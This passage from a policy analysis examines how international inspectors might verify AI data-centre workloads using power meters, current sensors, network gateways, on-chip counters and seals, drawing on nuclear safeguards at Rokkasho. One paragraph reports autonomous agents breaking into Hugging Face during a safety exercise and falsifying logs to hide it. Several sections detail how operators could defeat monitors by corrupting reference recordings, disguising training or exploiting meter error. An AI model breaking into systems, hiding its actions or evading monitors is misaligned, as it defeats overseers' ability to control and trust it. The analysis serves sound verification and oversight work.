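If the parties cannot find an acceptable method, GUAM's readings could serve only as a consistency check. The IAEA would then need to measure the holdup another way, perhaps with portable detectors, which would take more of the inspectors' time and could interrupt production.

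It is unclear whether the parties have settled the question since 2024. They probably still have time, because JNFL's 2024 schedule allows until March 2028 to finish J-MOX. In 2014 JNFL expected to finish the plant in October 2017, and in December 2017 it postponed completion from 2019 to 2022.

Once J-MOX is finished, it will still need powder from the reprocessing plant next door, which will probably miss its own target of March 2027. Committees have met for 20 years, but nobody has yet used the new arrangements in a working factory.

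## Sensors proposed for AI data centres, and who might share them

No international body inspects AI data centres, and no treaty gives one the right to do so, but researchers have proposed instruments for such inspections and tested a few. A national regulator would probably need its own use for the readings before it shared such an instrument with an international body, as JSGO does with the IAEA.

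### The diplomatic position in late 2026

In a July 2026 opinion piece, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina pointed out that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine an AI laboratory's work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models, but only under voluntary agreements with the developers.

The closest thing to a call for inspections was a joint statement on the most advanced AI, launched by the leaders of Finland and Norway on 21 September. The signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders had endorsed it, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain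 and France had not. The statement is not binding and creates no agency. A day later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Such a board would have no inspectors unless its members added them. On 3 December Canada's AI minister would not say whether governments had agreed to set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

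Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers do not extend to putting sensors in data centres. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

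The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also asking the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also cites a Financial Times report that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections weakened Trump.

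The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The main result that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As he described it, neither country gained access to the other's data centres.

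The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, national governments write and enforce the rules, and independent evaluators check compliance. Governments have not settled who would hold which powers.

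### What inspectors would need to find out

AI data centres mainly do two kinds of work. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights. Inference runs a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. An agreement might limit either, for example by requiring governments to approve large training runs or by allowing only inference at a site. Inspectors would then need to know whether the operator had declared its work correctly and whether the chips were also doing undeclared work.

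In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold, and that developers keep enough records to show inspectors how they trained the model. Others have since proposed many more methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms and arranges them in six layers, each meant to cover every step of verification. It warns that verification is only as strong as its weakest step.

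In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal verification tools were not yet technically feasible. They argue that more access, including physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for this.

### Power meters and current sensors

Data centres already have electricity meters for billing. A meter for the whole site shows roughly how big it is. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, a steady 15 megawatts would suggest about 10,000 busy chips. The meter reveals much less about what those chips are doing. Chips training one large model work and pause together, which can make the site's consumption rise and fall, but an operator could smooth out these changes with batteries or other work. Sharing the meter reading exposes few secrets, since the electricity company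 already has it.

Measuring the current to each chip reveals more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one NVIDIA H200, a processor (GPU) widely used for AI. A Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a cable, measured the chip's supply current about 200,000 times a second for a total of 23.4 hours. The chip's declared work was inference (reading prompts and generating text) and idling. Kimpson also used the chip for training, both openly and in five disguises, such as alternating training with declared inference or running the two side by side.

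The detection method needs no examples of training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of declared work, then used it to score each five-second window of current by how much it differed from them. The method flagged any window that scored higher than 95 per cent of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, however the training was disguised. In a continuous test, an alarm required three flagged windows out of five. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

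These results are very good, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. Kimpson also assumed that the operator could not touch the coil, and did not test the detector against an operator who tuned its disguise to beat it. False alarms would be a problem at scale, because 10,000 chips that each raised one every 8.8 hours would send inspectors about 1,100 an hour.

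Earlier tests used classifiers fitted to labelled examples of training and other work, and some disguises defeated them. Kimpson reports that a classifier built by Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training from electric current with 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar families of models. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one disguised form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. An additional test raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

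The method's greatest weakness is that inspectors have to record the declared work on the operator's chips. If a type of work is missing, the effect depends on which recordings omit it. When Kimpson left idling out of all the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake would be obvious. When idling was missing from the recordings used to fit the model but present in those used to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, yet it appeared to be working perfectly because it raised no false alarms.

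An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training during the recording used to set the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the original 340, and the monitor stopped detecting one form of training hidden alongside inference. Eighteen windows are 90 seconds of current and just over 5 per cent of the enlarged set. Since the threshold was the score that 5 per cent of the set exceeded, it now lay among the training scores. Inspectors who tested the monitor by training a model openly would not have found the fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training. An international body that accepted such a recording from a national regulator would have to trust the regulator's supervision of those few minutes.

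Raw current measurements could also reveal commercial secrets. They show the timing of each training step, so a competitor could probably work out when a company was training and for how long, and perhaps something about the model. At Kimpson's sampling rate, measuring 10,000 chips would produce about 345 terabytes a day. Analysing the measurements on site and sending out only the scores would reveal less and reduce the amount of data sent.

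### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap all traffic into and out of a data centre. Baker and colleagues had described a layer of network taps in 2025, and Harack and colleagues had considered network-level monitoring in a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

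The check would work roughly like this:

1. The gateway computes a hash of each piece of traffic and records the time.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and declares which workloads produced it.
3. The inspectors later choose a period, and the operator has to show that its declared workloads account for the traffic.

For inference, the operator could do this by running the declared model again on the stored prompts. The hashes would show whether the stored prompts and answers were genuine, and the new answers should match the old ones. The match may not be exact, because chips can add long lists of numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Inspectors would have to accept small differences without giving the operator room to hide other work. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest tests for faked workloads.

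Inference for outside customers involves a stream of prompts and answers, while training can run for weeks with much less traffic in or out of the data centre. If the chips are busy but there is little network traffic, that would need an explanation, which is a good reason to combine network taps with power readings. But a tap cannot show whether someone has carried a trained model out of the building on a disk.

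The gateway's hashes reveal almost nothing about the content of the traffic, but the traffic's timing and volume reveal how much business the company is doing. Repeating a workload exposes much more, including customers' prompts and the model's weights, so it would have to be done on a machine that both sides trusted. A site averaging 100 gigabits of traffic a second would also have to store about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for each day that inspectors might want to check.

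The gateway exists only as a schematic design. Taps on the links between chips would reveal more about training, but Baker and colleagues consider them hard to build. Those links carry far more data than the line out of the building, and an operator would not want a device there that could slow the chips down.

### On-chip counters and signed workload reports

AI chips already measure their own power use, temperature, memory use and activity, and operators use the readings to run their data centres. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether such readings could reveal training. According to Kimpson, their classifier reached 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of GPU, but detection fell to 43 per cent when training was disguised using knowledge of the classifier.

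Inspectors could collect these readings cheaply, since the sensors are already inside the chips. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could change them before anyone signed them. Kimpson's coil avoids this problem by measuring the current from outside.

Inspectors could get more direct answers from a signed workload report. The chip, or a secure processor beside it, would record which program had run, for how long and on how many chips, and sign the record with a private key. The report could include the total number of calculations and a hash of the model. Inspectors could then add up the calculations in a training run without seeing the model, though a competitor who saw the total could still work out how much the company had invested in it. Recent NVIDIA data-centre chips can already sign a report on their own identity and built-in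 software, but proving what work a chip has done is considerably harder. Baker and colleagues outline how workload reports could work.

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, so China and the United States would each have to trust processors designed in the other country. The gateway design is meant to avoid this by not requiring a processor that both sides trust.

### Cameras and seals

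A camera can show technicians installing, moving or removing chips, but not what the chips are calculating. Seals on cabinets and cable ducts would work as they do at Rokkasho. Cameras and seals would mainly protect the other evidence. Kimpson assumes, for instance, that the operator cannot touch the coil, which would require a seal or a camera in a real data centre. Cameras and seals could also help inspectors notice a disk being taken out of the building.

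Cameras would expose the layout of the site, the type and number of chips, and the movements of staff. Operators often guard the design of their server halls, so they might accept seals more readily than cameras. Both have been used at nuclear sites for decades, so they are the most mature of the proposed instruments. Inspectors would still have to adapt them to buildings where technicians replace faulty parts every day.

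### Which readings a national regulator would want

Most of the technical proposals leave out national regulators. Kimpson's test involves only an operator and a verifier, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* has a "Prover" and a "Verifier". Scher and Thiergart also focus on agreements between countries, but they note that the same methods could help a government regulate companies at home. Sharing sensors is most plausible where international verification and domestic regulation overlap.

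In the EU, they overlap on the amount of computing. Uuk reports that several civil society groups, including The Future Society, wrote to EU leaders pointing out that the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Under the EU's AI Act, a model falls under the strictest rules by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At 400 trillion useful calculations a second each, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach that total. A regulator could check a company's figure against a month of electricity bills and chip counters, so it would have little need for a sensor that detects five seconds of hidden training.

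On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Officials enforcing that rule would want to know where the chips are and who is renting them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, cites a study on verifying the location of AI chips. But the United States is trying to stay ahead of China, so it would have little reason to share this information with a body that included China.

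Network records have the clearest use for both a national regulator and an international body. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator would therefore value a record that the agents could not reach. A gateway that stored only hashes of the traffic would show whether the company's own copy was complete and unaltered, though not where the agents had gone.

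The same record could help prevent a crisis between governments. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, and an authenticated log would be better evidence than an assurance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Under his proposal, which does not involve shared sensors, national authorities would be the first to receive the information.

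Electrical current sensors on individual chips are the hardest to justify for domestic regulation. A regulator that suspects a company of hiding a training run can demand documents, question staff and impose fines. The EU's AI Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers. An international body would have more use for the sensors, because the government might be helping to hide the training. A government might still support the sensors if it wanted to prove its compliance to a rival.

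| Instrument | Stage reached | Main use to a national regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | In everyday use | Checking the scale of a company's computing |
| Current sensor on each chip | Tested on one chip | Little, unless it suspects hidden training |
| Network gateway | Schematic design | Investigating incidents |
| On-chip counters | In everyday use; tested for detecting training | Checking how much computing a training run used |
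| Signed workload reports | Proposed | The same, with less reliance on the operator |
| Cameras and seals | In everyday use at nuclear sites | Tracking export-controlled chips; protecting other sensors |

The regulator also needs access to the building. The European Commission can fine an American company that sells its models in Europe, but it cannot install a meter in a Texas data centre. Many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, so an international body's national partner would often be the US government, which currently opposes international control of AI. The EU is more willing, but it has authority over fewer of the largest sites.

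Accascina expects the arrangements now forming between AI laboratories and their host governments to become the pattern for later decisions, because extending them will be easier than building a multilateral alternative. If he is right, national regulators may choose their sensors and negotiate access years before an international body exists. That body would then have to decide whether to trust equipment it had no part in designing, or pay to modify or replace it.

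## Would the Rokkasho rules work in an AI data centre?

An international body that inherited a regulator's sensors could start from the rules for shared instruments at Rokkasho. Nobody has tried those rules in a data centre. Except where a source is named, the judgements below are inferred from the Rokkasho record and early research on AI sensors.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Plutonium remains after a plant processes it, so inspectors who doubt a canister's contents can weigh it again later, and a kilogram missing from one tank must be somewhere else. A computation leaves no comparable material to measure. After an undeclared training run, the chips are free for other work, and the operator can copy or delete the model. If a meter was broken during the run, inspectors could not repeat the reading and would have to rely on the operator's records.

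Inspectors could at least count the chips in an AI data centre. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She matches the physical inventory listing, in which a plant itemises all its nuclear material, with a confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, networking and cooling. She rates the list's feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The list would also show only how much computing a site could do.

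The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports two more limits that researchers have noted. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Some writers reject the analogy. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that IAEA-style verification would not work because AI is intangible. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Stewart (2023), who works in non-proliferation, raised doubts in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*.

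*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have nothing equivalent to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also finds no AI counterpart to physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards.

People who use nuclear verification as a model for AI mostly want to verify something else. Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips would shrink to a level governments had managed before. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage also thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing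 is better than many people believe.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The doubters are persuasive about capabilities, since no meter could show that a model is dangerous. Their case is weaker for large training runs, which need buildings, electricity and many chips. The Rokkasho rules could only help with these runs, and even there Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that the amount of computing is not a permanent stand-in for capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing, and models can gain abilities without new training by computing for longer when they answer.

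### Early involvement in design carries over

The IAEA was involved early at Rokkasho but could not specify what it needed. Researchers can already specify some of what an AI data centre's power meters would need to do. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site's electricity use to find out what kind of meter would reveal a large training run. The method relies on the shared rhythm of the chips, which alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results.

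The method follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of the simulated runs and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of the observations that contained no run. To do this, it needed a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, and equipment between the chips and the meter that left the rhythm mostly intact. When that equipment suppressed almost all of the signal near the rhythm's frequency, detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. A billing meter that records only a total every few minutes would miss the rhythm.

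Architects could plan for these requirements now, for example by including a sealed cabinet on the chips' side of any batteries and leaving space for a second meter. The figures may change once someone tests the method on a real site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests borrowing the IAEA's checks on a plant's design, so that inspectors could look for hidden rooms containing undeclared chips.

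Retrofitting instruments should be easier than it was at Tokai, because nobody has to run cables through radioactive cells. Keeping up with changes would be harder. The building lasts for decades, but the hardware and software inside can change within months. A committee like the one for J-MOX, which approves each instrument stage by stage and normally meets twice a year, would fall behind. Inspectors would do better to settle access, cable routes and meter positions early and use a faster procedure for new chips.

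### Vulnerability assessment needs to cover more

At Rokkasho, assessors try to defeat an instrument set up the way the parties will use it. An AI monitor also relies on a statistical model of permitted work, which an operator can attack without touching the instrument.

Kimpson's current-sensor experiment shows that no single test catches every such fault. The monitor with idling missing from part of its reference flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly run training, so inspectors would have exposed it by running some training themselves. The same test would not have exposed the monitor whose reference the operator had corrupted with training. Assessors would therefore have to attack the recordings and the way inspectors make them, as well as the sensor. They would probably have to repeat the work whenever the chips or permitted workloads changed.

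Finding independent assessors would be difficult if the parties were rivals. Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, working from agreed assumptions about the cheater. The panel would disclose its funding, and others would independently replicate its work. It would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep sensitive methods secret. He worries that opponents of an agreement could otherwise present every imaginable way to evade it as proof that nobody can verify it.

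No assessment can settle how much risk is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The IAEA's head of safeguards also decides how much risk is acceptable when approving a joint use arrangement. The United States and China might not want to let an international official make that decision for their data centres.

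### Seals and international control work outside the chip

This rule suits power meters, cameras and network taps. A power meter is in one respect easier to seal than anything in a reprocessing plant, because the operator has no urgent reason to break the seal. Inspectors can clamp a sensor around a cable without cutting it, so the site keeps running if the sensor fails, and the operator has its own meters. Inspectors would still have to account for every other source of electricity, including generators, batteries and any second grid connection.

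The rule fails for sensors inside the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that inspectors could trust their readings only with protected circuits and firmware that do not yet exist. The IAEA's rule on patches would not solve this. If only the international body could install updates, an operator might have to keep handling customers' data on thousands of machines with a known security flaw. Inspectors should therefore use on-chip readings only as a consistency check, like the strip charts at Karlsruhe.

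Inspectors also have to confirm that the seals are intact. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. If an operator had tampered with 1 per cent of a large number of racks, checking 100 at random would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

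### Signing near the sensor needs a device both sides trust

The electronics that digitise and sign a power meter's readings can sit in one sealed box beside the cable. As with the pressure gauges at Rokkasho, a signature does not help if the quantity measured is misleading, for example because batteries have smoothed the site's load.

The parties at Rokkasho accept electronics that the IAEA controls, but rival governments might each suspect a processor that the other side had designed. For a power meter, one answer would be to attach two sealed boxes to the same sensor, one for each party, with separate keys.

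The proposed network gateway avoids the problem differently. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes passive splitters that copy the light in an optical fibre. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together through a "coin-flip" protocol, so neither can choose the result. The gateway is also meant to remove hidden messages that hashes would not expose, such as information coded in the timing of the traffic. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

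Copying network traffic is riskier than copying a tank's pressure readings, because the traffic may contain customers' conversations or the model's weights. At Rokkasho, delayed release protects most readings, but a copy of the weights would never be safe to release. The gateway therefore stores only hashes, and the original data go to a privacy-preserving facility if an auditor challenges them. Records from network taps should leave out the content altogether.

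### Releasing readings only after the declaration

In an illustrative case, a data centre has a steady load of 100 megawatts, and a national regulator and an international body share one electricity meter. Over 720 hours, about a month, the site uses 72,000 megawatt-hours, so an error of 0.5 per cent is 360 megawatt-hours.

Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations that one accelerator board, a circuit board carrying an AI chip, draws up to 850 watts plus 250 watts of overhead, or 1.1 kilowatts in total. That is 792 kilowatt-hours a month. The meter's error would then be enough to run about 455 boards. A larger allowance for cooling would reduce that number.

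Suppose the operator declares how much electricity its approved work and cooling used, inspectors can check the approved work separately, and the meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The inspectors raise an alarm if the reading exceeds the declaration by more than three standard deviations, or 1,080 megawatt-hours.

The operator secretly does work that uses exactly 1,080 megawatt-hours and leaves it out of the declaration. If the operator hasn't seen the reading, the chance of an alarm is one half, as in the plutonium example. If it sees the reading first and finds it 200 megawatt-hours too high, it can avoid the alarm by adding 200 to its cooling figure. Inspectors would struggle to dispute a change of less than 0.3 per cent of the site's consumption.

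The last column of the table gives the time the hidden boards would need to do 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for its strictest rules. These times assume that each board does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and that the boards work together on one model.

| Operator | Electricity it can hide each month | Boards | Time to 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the reading first, no risk of an alarm | 1,080 MWh | 1,364 | 7 months |
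| Declares blind, 5 per cent risk each month | 488 MWh | 616 | 16 months |

Over those 16 months, the blind operator would have a 56 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm, if the meter's errors were independent from month to month. The rule is worth keeping, but it needs several changes.

A month is too long, because if the whole site trained one model, its 91,000 or so boards would reach 10²⁵ calculations in about three days. Daley notes that a system which detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. His reference case, a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, requires developers to declare large runs in advance. Advance declaration would also remove most of the advantage of an early look at the readings, because the operator would commit itself before there were any. The body would still have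 to withhold the live signal, or an operator could watch the meter and stop its hidden work just before it triggered the alarm.

Releasing the reading afterwards is also risky. The operator has its own meters on the same supply, so one released reading would give it a good idea of the shared meter's error. A calibration error may stay much the same for months, and the operator could exploit it in each later declaration. The body could instead report only whether the declaration had passed, and recalibrate or exchange the meter at unpredictable times.

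The fast readings that reveal training need even more protection, since an operator could use them to practise hiding it. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work between exchanges of results. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, although a full day of monitoring caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In tests on a small model, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. An operator that could see its scores might find a disguise that needs less computing, so the body should never release them. The IAEA has a precedent for this, since Tolk and Zendel accept that a partner may never receive some data.

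### What the electricity total leaves open

The example assumed that inspectors could calculate how much electricity the approved work should have used. In practice they could only estimate it roughly, and that uncertainty would weaken the check far more than the meter's half per cent error.

In their work on total energy, Kimpson and colleagues measured an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip. The energy needed for one calculation varied about 25-fold, mainly because chips can store numbers with more or fewer digits. Even with a fixed number format, the energy varied by a factor of two, depending largely on the values the chip was multiplying.

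An operator can use this variation to hide work. The researchers ran an honest job on values that take a lot of energy to process. They then ran a dishonest job with the same number of declared calculations on values that take little energy, and used the energy saved for hidden calculations. The two jobs used the same total energy. The hidden work came to as much as 41 per cent of what the chip could have done in that time.

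They also calculated an upper limit on the hidden work, assuming the cheat had every advantage at once. It was 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Inspectors could lower the limit to about 34 per cent by running the declared work again on their own hardware, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100 per cent. It falls to about 6 per cent only with further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the state of the chip.

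These figures come from one model of chip, and the energy readings came from the chip itself. The researchers do not claim that the figures apply to a whole site. Still, a more accurate electricity meter would do little to help. Inspectors would be like someone at Rokkasho who could weigh a tank of solution perfectly but could not sample it to find out how much plutonium it held.

### Separate evaluation has to be stricter

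At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese side can measure a sample together and then judge the result separately. In AI, the national regulator's motives would be more doubtful, because its government may be competing to lead the field. For example, a US regulator reading a meter in a Texas data centre works for a government that could benefit from a hidden American training run. That government would also have reason to worry about what foreign analysts at an international body learned from the meter.

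Daley lists some of what they might learn in the course of checking compliance:

- how quickly a country can mobilise its computing
- where its bottlenecks are
- which sites do national-security work
- how a leading laboratory organises its training

Even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could later reanalyse stored data with better tools. Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", in which the monitoring system would separate the compliance result from all other information and the inspected party could check what inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

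Filtering the readings conflicts with separate evaluation, because if a sealed computer at the site gave out only "yes" or "no", the regulator and the international body would both be relying on the same program. A compromise would be to let each run its own program inside the sealed computer and to keep the raw readings on site under both their seals, as the IAEA and Japan already do with sensitive design documents at Rokkasho. Either party could then re-examine a disputed result without taking the readings away.

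The two programs also need separate reference recordings, because training hidden in a shared one would cause errors in both. The international body would need staff in the building for at least one recording of its own.

Brundage thinks an "IAEA for AI" would need a highly international staff and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He adds that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. Governments can still act on other grounds even when a good evaluation has established what happened.

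### Checks that are not shared matter more

At Rokkasho, an instrument that the operator cannot read may reveal false readings from a shared one, because the plutonium has to go somewhere. The closest equivalent in a data centre is heat. Almost all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat, so an independent measurement of the cooling system could reveal a cable that bypassed the electricity meter, although it could not show what the chips had calculated.

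Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing government reports with data from its own inspections and other material such as open sources. She suggests building an open-source database for AI and rates it highly feasible, because nobody needs permission from a government or company to create it. A national regulator could not block it or tip off an operator about its contents. But news reports and shipping records would seldom show what a particular group of chips was doing, so the database would be more useful for finding undeclared sites than for checking declared ones.

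Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties jointly monitor the entrances through which chips arrive and leave, citing START, a US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent. Inside the building, however, they think international inspectors would be more likely to install their own cameras than to use the operator's.

If the unshared checks failed, the body could not remeasure the computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead require the operator to switch off the chips if the treaty's technical body could not get enough assurance that they were not doing prohibited work. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This rule would give operators a strong reason to keep the sensors working. It would also make an accidental fault far more expensive than a recount at Rokkasho, and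 a rival government could benefit from a false alarm.

### One shared meter or two

The best argument for sharing instruments is that it could give an international body access. A national regulator can have legal authority over a data centre, while a new international body might have none. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote intelligence. Today, a government that refused foreign equipment might still let an international body read its regulator's meter. Sharing would also spread the cost, leave the operator with one device to accommodate, and reduce the number of copies of the readings that could be stolen.

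The main argument for separate meters is independence. If the regulator's government wanted to hide a run, it would know the shared meter's faults and could tell the operator about them. A second meter would also reveal when the first had drifted. Rokkasho's engineers often had to share instruments because there was no room for a second one, but a clamp around a power cable takes up little space. Saving money is also a weak reason to share, because Ehinger and Johnson thought separate equipment might have been cheaper at Rokkasho, though nobody has published a comparable estimate for data centres.

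The separate arrangement looks better for power. The regulator could have the monthly total, which it needs to judge how much computing a company has. The international body would keep its own fast meter and withhold its scores. Both could use the same cabinets, cable routes and right of entry, which probably account for most of the practical difficulty. The case for sharing is stronger for a network gateway, because a second device would be another place where customers' data could leak.

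Governments may choose to share a meter anyway, especially if the regulator's is already in place when negotiations begin. The international body should then insist on room to add its own meter later. Until it does, it could use the shared readings to look for inconsistencies, but it should not rely on them alone to certify that a site had followed the rules.
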